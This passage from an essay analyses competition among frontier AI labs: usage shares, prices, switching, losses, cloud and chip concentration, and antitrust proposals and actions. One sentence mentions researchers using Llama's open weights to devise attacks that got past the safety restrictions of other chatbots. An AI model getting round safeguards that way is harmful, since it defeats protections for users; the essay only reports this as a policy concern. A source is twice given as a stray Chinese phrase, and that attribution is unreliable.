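Its most striking figure concerns a large marketplace for developers. The three largest US labs had about 72% of usage there in June 2025 and 29% a year later, according to Jones (2026), in *New CCIA Study Finds Generative AI Market Remains Dynamic and Competitive*. If usage means tokens, as it does in OpenRouter's rankings, this exaggerates the change in the labs' revenue. Suppose that all other models on the marketplace cost a tenth as much per token. The three labs' share of spending would then be

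29 × 10 / (29 × 10 + 71 × 1) = 80%

compared with 96% a year earlier. The real figure depends on the mix of models, but a collapse in tokens can go with a modest decline in revenue. Developers who use such a marketplace are also unusually willing to try new models.

The study also reports that startups received 63% of spending on AI applications in 2025, up from 36% in 2024. This is good evidence of competition in applications but weak evidence about foundation models, because many of these startups have to buy access to a model from one of the labs.

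### Prices and switching

Estimates of how fast prices have fallen vary with the measure used. The OECD's quality-adjusted index fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or by roughly half each year. Demirer and colleagues followed the cheapest model at each level of performance, and found that the price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years. RBB reports a 98% fall for GPT-4's level of performance, but its estimate starts from a price in late 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4.

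The average price customers paid on OpenRouter stayed roughly constant in 2025 because they kept moving to better models. Korinek and Vipra's forecast depends on that behaviour. But in December 2025, 90% of tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or less on an index where the top model scored above 0.7, so a lab can evidently find customers without having the leading model.

Closed models also do not sell like the identical products in Bertrand competition. Weighted by usage, their prices changed in only 0.9% of weekly observations, compared with 10.5% for open-weight models, which many companies can host. In *Demand for LLMs*, an earlier study of OpenRouter, Fradkin (2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained more popular than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Claude cost $3 per million tokens to Gemini's $1.25 and did worse on a coding benchmark. On its release,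 Claude 3.7 mainly replaced Claude 3.5 and took no obvious share from rivals. Fradkin concluded that customers see the models as different products, which gives labs some power over prices. If so, the market in 2024 was further from Bertrand pricing than Korinek and Vipra thought, and more labs can survive.

Many companies use more than one model, but the evidence suggests that few switch providers. According to RBB, 78% of companies use two or more model families. Demirer and colleagues found that about half of the firms on Microsoft's Azure cloud used more than one model by mid-2025, but that most of these did over 90% of their work with a single model. Many firms seem to keep a second model mainly to experiment with. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* reports that only 11% of business teams changed provider within a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used.

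Market shares could still move so much because the market was growing quickly. Suppose a leader has half of a $100 market, and the market then triples to $300. If the leader keeps its existing $50 in sales but wins only a tenth of the new spending, its share falls from 50% to 23%. Customer inertia protects existing sales, but they soon become a small part of a fast-growing market. It would protect the leader much better once growth slows, so the turnover of 2024–2026 may not last.

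### Losses, training costs and capital

Neither of the two largest independent labs covered its costs in the third quarter of 2026. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that OpenAI made an operating loss of $10.9 billion, which means it spent about $2.10 for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic came much closer. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that it made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, then a loss of $567 million in the third, when it spent $5 billion on short-term compute. One profitable quarter is limited evidence, but it shows that a lab can cover its current costs while several strong rivals remain in the market.

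The forecast depends on whether training costs grow faster than what customers pay. If costs multiply by 3.09 each year, as Korinek and Vipra assume, the cost of training a frontier model would rise from $130 million in December 2023 to about $3.8 billion in December 2026. If costs only doubled each year, it would reach about $1 billion. Korinek estimated $10 billion for 2026 in a talk two years earlier.

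Revenue has grown at a similar rate. Anthropic and OpenAI together took in $27 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of $108 billion. That is 36 times the $3 billion that all customers spent on generative AI in 2023, or growth of about 3.1 times a year. On these rough numbers, demand has kept pace with costs, which may be why the market has not yet tipped. However, the cost figures are projections, the 2023 figure may cover a narrower set of products, and revenue has to pay for inference as well as training.

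Labs are betting that growth will continue. AP reports that Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on compute and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within twelve months. That $70 billion is roughly what Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. If demand slows, these commitments will remain and could set off the shake-out that Korinek and Vipra described.

The sums also show how much the barrier to entry has risen since 2023, when Vipra and Korinek thought that compute costs would not deter entrants for long. Anthropic raised $107 billion from its listing and a private sale of shares, according to Pejic. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off its listing until 2027. Pejic concludes that only Anthropic and Google can now keep up. This seems premature, since OpenAI's quarterly revenue had just grown by almost half and its chatbot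 still had the most users. But the idea that access to capital determines who stays at the frontier is close to Korinek and Vipra's argument.

### Chips, clouds and ownership

The markets for the cloud computing and chips that models run on are more clearly concentrated. In 2023 three companies had 74% of the world cloud market and Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, according to figures that the OECD cites. More recent data do not suggest much change. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.9% in the first quarter of its 2027 financial year, 防冷涂的腊 reports, almost exactly what it was in 2024. In Britain, fewer than 1% of customers change their main cloud provider each year, compared with the 11% of business teams that changed their model provider.

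The five largest US technology companies spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and the OECD cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. Some also own stakes in AI labs. Amazon has invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which trains its models on Amazon's chips and in its data centres. Google doesn't need such a partner because it has its own chips, cloud, models and ways to reach users. Gemini's share of chatbot traffic tripled in a year, plausibly because Google can put it into search and Android phones, though better models may explain part of the rise.

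There is less evidence that cloud companies have shut out rival model developers. Anthropic sells its models through Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as Amazon's, even though Google and Microsoft offer competing models. For now, a cloud company seems to gain more from offering a popular model than from withholding it. That could change if its own models became good enough to replace the ones it resells.

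### Whether the leader is pulling away

Among public models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each led for roughly a year, according to Demirer and colleagues, but leads since April 2024 have been shorter. RBB counted 13 changes at the top of a coding leaderboard in 22 months. If the intelligence feedback loop were already strong at one lab, that lab's models should instead be moving further ahead and staying ahead for longer.

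The gaps between the leading models have narrowed too. According to 防冷涂的腊, the top four models on the Arena leaderboard were about 97 points apart at one point in 2025. By March 2026, the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another. Under the rating formula, a model rated 97 points higher than another has a 64% chance of winning a comparison, and one rated 25 points higher has a 54% chance. In November 2024, the leader had a 58% chance against the fourth-placed model.

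These figures do not rule out the loop, because every leading lab can use its own models to write code, and the gap between labs need not grow if they all speed up together. Arena's votes may also miss differences in how well models do the long programming and research tasks that matter most for building the next model.

Public rankings also leave out the models that a lab keeps for itself or shares with only a few partners, and any large lead would be among those models. Anthropic initially gave only some companies access to its Mythos models, for cybersecurity reasons. The OECD warns that such releases can give the chosen companies an undue advantage over their competitors.

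## Competition policy: what the authors proposed and what authorities have done

In 2023 Korinek and Vipra wanted governments to treat frontier AI models partly as a market and partly as a utility. Antitrust authorities would keep the market open to new firms, and regulators would set standards for the firms already in it, because customers with few alternatives can't punish a bad supplier by leaving. By late 2024 the labs were competing hard, and Korinek and Vipra no longer proposed licences, price caps or break-ups. They kept a few ideas from utility law, mainly equal treatment of customers, and concentrated on the forces that might tip the market towards concentration.

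### Treating labs as utilities

Under the 2023 plan, a lab might need a licence that depended on its safety, prices and service. It might have to report outages, submit to audits and publish basic facts about its models. Korinek and Vipra also proposed requiring labs to spend on safety research in proportion to the risks of their models, an idea borrowed from the rule that banks must hold capital against their risks.

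Prices would be the hardest part to regulate. Suppose a regulator caps the price for the single firm in the earlier cost example at its average cost, $11.30 per million tokens. If the cost of inference then halves to $5, the firm earns a $5 profit per million tokens, or $500 million over the model's life. The regulator could remove this profit by lowering the cap to $6.30, but a firm that expects this has little reason to cut its costs. Korinek and Vipra acknowledged that regulators may not know a lab's true costs, which also change quickly, and that political pressure for low prices could lead to underinvestment or worse quality.

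Break-ups would separate a company's functions, as happened with the telephone company AT&T. In one version, investors in frontier labs could not also invest in computing power, so Amazon and Google would have to give up their stakes in Anthropic. Labs would lose some of the few investors who can afford to fund training.

Regulation can also reduce competition. Korinek and Vipra noted that many compliance costs are fixed, so large companies bear them more easily. Such rules raise F for every firm and strengthen the tendency towards natural monopoly. Korinek and Vipra accepted this drawback when they proposed that AI products meet the same standards of liability, licensing and professional ethics as human providers, a proposal they kept in 2024. Some American hospitals penalise nurses who override an algorithm that turns out to be right, which encourages nurses to follow it against their own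 judgement.

### Remedies for each cause of concentration

To counter data feedback, Korinek and Vipra proposed public training datasets and, in some cases, compulsory data sharing. A smaller lab could then train on conversations or searches that other companies hosted. The main obstacle is privacy law, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts transfers of personal data between firms. This protects users but leaves the largest collections with the companies that already hold them. Data silos avoid this conflict by limiting how a company uses its own data. Google, for example, might have to train its models without data from one of its services. However, silos don't give rivals any data, and they may make the company's own products worse.

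Two of the proposals address customer inertia. Common standards for APIs, the interfaces through which software calls a model, would let a business change models without rewriting its programs. The business would still have to test the new model, and a common standard may not cover new features. Aggregators would give consumers several chatbots for one flat fee. Suppose two chatbots each cost $20 a month, and a user of the first would get only $5 of value from the second. This user won't buy a second subscription, but might pay an aggregator $25 for both. Heavy users could cost the aggregator more than they pay, because it collects a flat fee while the labs may charge it by the token.

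To counter the intelligence feedback loop, Korinek and Vipra proposed requiring labs to share research results and give outsiders swift access to their best tools. Both measures would shrink the private lead that the loop depends on. But a lab that must share its discoveries has less reason to fund the research behind them, and access to a model makes distillation easier. Public funding for research would avoid the first problem, but taxpayers would pay for it.

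Korinek and Vipra recommended countering vertical integration with closer merger review, scrutiny of exclusive contracts and stronger powers to stop harmful acquisitions in advance. Merger rules based on market share can miss the purchase of a young company whose share is still small. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, regulators presume harm in a highly concentrated market if a merger adds more than 100 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The index rises by twice the product of the merging firms' shares, so a leader with 50% that buys a startup with 0.5% adds only 2 × 50 × 0.5 = 50 points.

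Undoing a merger is slow. The Financial Times article *AI poses a new antitrust problem* recounts the US government's case against Facebook (now Meta) over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The government lost because the judge ruled that Meta was not a monopoly, but even if it had won, a remedy might not have arrived until 2029.

A non-discrimination rule would make labs offer similar customers similar terms, even customers that compete with them. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) give an example in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*. In mid-2025 Anthropic cut off access to Claude for Windsurf, a coding tool that competed with its own, after reports that OpenAI might buy the company. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company that might soon belong to a rival. Windsurf could still use other labs' models,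 so the foreclosure was incomplete, but the case shows that a lab will use its control over access. The main difficulty with the rule is deciding which differences in terms are fair. A lab may have good reasons to offer a discount for large orders, or to refuse a customer it considers unsafe.

### Safety against competition

Several of these remedies would spread powerful models more widely. Open release helps competition, but a developer can't recall an openly released model that proves dangerous. The 2023 paper cites an early example: researchers used the published parameters of Meta's Llama to devise attacks that got past the safety restrictions of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. Competition may also lead labs to take less care over safety. Korinek and Vipra concluded in 2024 that if AI came to pose serious risks, the benefits of a competitive market "may have to be sacrificed".

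In 2023 Korinek and Vipra had given more weight to the opposite danger, that monopoly profits would speed up risky development and pay for lobbying. A dominant lab could also use its buying power to get chips and engineers on better terms. A monopolist has less need to hurry than a lab with close rivals, but it has more money to spend on faster development, so economic theory alone does not settle which market is safer.

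In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to hold back more capable models until it had adequate safeguards, which is some evidence that rivalry erodes safety. The company argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also said that government regulation was progressing slowly and that no company could achieve some safeguards alone. It kept a narrower promise to delay development if it had a significant lead and the risk of catastrophe was serious.

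The first reason is close to Korinek and Vipra's argument, and the remaining promise suggests that Anthropic thinks a lab in the lead can be more cautious. But these are a company's explanations for loosening its own rules, and a weaker promise doesn't prove that its models became less safe. The case also doesn't show that having fewer labs would help, since a single close rival could create the same pressure. Binding rules for every lab would address Anthropic's complaint without reducing the number of firms.

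### What authorities have done

The US Federal Trade Commission studied the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. Its staff reported in January 2025 that the cloud companies had gained rights to a share of revenue, some consultation or control rights, and access to confidential information. The AI labs had to spend much of the money they received on their partners' cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for labs to change partners and for other developers to obtain computing power and engineers. They did not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

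The Google search case produced firmer measures. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta barred Google from exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, Chrome browser or Gemini app, and ordered it to share some search data with qualified competitors. He refused to make Google sell Chrome, and Google may still pay companies to feature its products. The government had also asked that Google sell its stakes in AI companies, but withdrew that request in March 2025.

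The ban on exclusive contracts should help rival chatbots reach phone users, though Google can still build Gemini into its own search engine. In ProMarket, Asad Ramzanali and Joel Thayer call the remedies "lax". They argue that Google built its lead in AI with money, data and computing power from an illegal search monopoly, and that the appeals court should consider this when it reviews the remedies.

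Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined the main AI partnerships and blocked none of them. In September 2024 it decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger, but cleared it because Inflection was a weak competitor. In March 2025 it found that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not taken control, so there was no merger to review. It also concluded that Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic fell outside its merger powers.

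The European Commission considered the Inflection deal a merger too, but dropped its review in September 2024 after national authorities withdrew their requests for one. Germany's competition authority agreed that it was a merger but found that Inflection did too little business in Germany for a review. These decisions establish that hiring a startup's staff and licensing its technology can count as a merger, as Korinek and Vipra wanted, although the deal went ahead everywhere.

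The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses need to reach their customers. Korinek and Vipra thought it suited foundation models but might be too slow, because a company has to meet the criteria for three years. The Commission can also designate a company that misses the numerical thresholds, but only after an investigation. Korinek and Vipra also feared that heavy regulation would drive developers away from Europe, since Google and Anthropic had already released some models later there than elsewhere. By May 2026, according to Ramzanali and Wheeler, the Commission had decided not to extend the Act to generative AI services.

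The Act still covers AI in the services of existing gatekeepers. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must let rival AI services use Android features available to Gemini, what search data Google must share, and whether chatbot providers may receive that data. The Commission also began investigating Meta under ordinary antitrust law in December 2025, over terms that shut rival AI assistants out of WhatsApp. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms that month, and in February 2026 the Commission said it intended to impose interim measures.

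The EU has gone further in regulating risk. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). OpenAI must now assess and reduce risks from ChatGPT's search function, pay for independent audits and give access to data. These duties resemble the quality regulation that Korinek and Vipra proposed in 2023, but they don't require OpenAI to treat competitors fairly or make switching easier.

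| Proposal | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Data sharing | Adopted in part: the US remedies and the Digital Markets Act cover Google's search data |
| Data silos | Adopted for gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act |
| Common interfaces | Under way for Android, but not as a standard for all models |
| Disclosure of research | Adopted in part: the EU's AI Act requires documentation of models, but not publication of research |
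| Swift access to the best tools | Not part of any of these measures |
| Merger review of partnerships and hiring deals | Tried, without blocking a deal |
| Limits on exclusive contracts | Adopted for the distribution of Gemini in the United States |
| Non-discrimination by labs | Proposed in the United States; the EU declined to extend the Digital Markets Act |
| Licences | China requires many public chatbots to register, largely to control content |
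| Price caps | Not part of any of these measures |
| Break-ups | A US court refused to order the sale of Chrome |

Authorities have mostly acted against companies that were already dominant in search, phones or messaging. They have done much less about the terms on which independent labs sell their models.

### Acting early or waiting

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, wants regulators to act before the investment boom ends. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026), he warns that a crash like those in the railway industry could let dominant firms absorb their rivals. Inflection's end shows how this could happen. Railway regulation came late. The US Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act in 1887, but the limits on railway owners did not take effect until nearly two decades later, according to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure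 Boom May Break Historical Patterns*.

Ownership ties could make a crash worse. Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported about $28.7 billion in similar paper gains. Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* argues for forcing companies to unwind such stakes. West (2026) likewise urged Congress to intervene before a crisis, in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee. But forcing investors out early could cause the shortage of money that it is meant to prevent.

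Goldstein and Salib (2026) make the case for waiting in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. They argue that other developers can match a frontier model about six months later at a fraction of the cost, so a leader can charge high prices only briefly. Labs also now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes. This method depends more on well-designed practice environments than on large numbers of users.

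Goldstein and Salib add that some market power may be useful. Firms innovate most when they face enough competition to make them try, but not so much that they can't profit from success. With about four firms at the frontier and fast followers behind them, the market may already be close to that balance. Utility regulation would require officials to decide which improvements are worthwhile, and even leading researchers disagree about that. Even if AI turned out to be a natural monopoly, Goldstein and Salib think the best policy might be "nothing, at least for now".

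This is a good argument against price regulation, but it does not address much of Korinek and Vipra's case. Korinek and Vipra already considered user data a minor advantage. Goldstein and Salib also set aside vertical integration, though most of the competition cases so far concern it. Their evidence that following the leading developers is cheap includes a report that DeepSeek trained a model for $294,000. That figure excludes the roughly $6 million cost of the base model it was built on.

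The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because some decisions are easier to postpone than others. A government can cap prices after a monopoly appears, but it can't easily recreate a lab whose staff have moved to Microsoft. This favours reviewing mergers early and waiting to regulate prices. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) takes a compatible view. Drawing on America's 1996 telecommunications law, it argues that regulators should oversee how owners behave, because the technology changes too quickly for detailed rules.

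In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) looks for policies that would work however the market develops. Gahntz considers four scenarios, which differ in how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one.

| | Interchangeable models | Distinct models |
|---|---|---|
| Little capital needed | **Generic AI:** models are cheap, and value moves to applications and distribution | **Specialized Frontiers:** labs lead in particular fields through their own data |
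| Much capital needed | **Brent Crude AI:** a few huge firms sell a commodity, and infrastructure owners gain most | **Big AI:** scaling keeps paying off, and a few labs earn oligopoly profits |

Gahntz describes four scenarios and thinks the labs' valuations make sense only in Big AI, the one that corresponds to Korinek and Vipra's forecast. The 2026 market looks closest to Big AI, since frontier labs need enormous sums and customers do not treat their models as identical. But chip and cloud companies do well in all four scenarios, so Gahntz recommends making cloud services easier to leave, requiring interoperability, buying from alternative suppliers with public money and attaching conditions to public spending on AI. CFG's *AI preparedness* similarly proposes twenty policies for Europe that CFG expects to work in five different futures.

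Making it easier to switch cloud providers is a sensible place to start, because so few customers change their main provider. It would do less to increase competition in chips. Korinek and Vipra thought regulators would find that extraordinarily difficult, but should at least prevent the chip market from becoming more concentrated.
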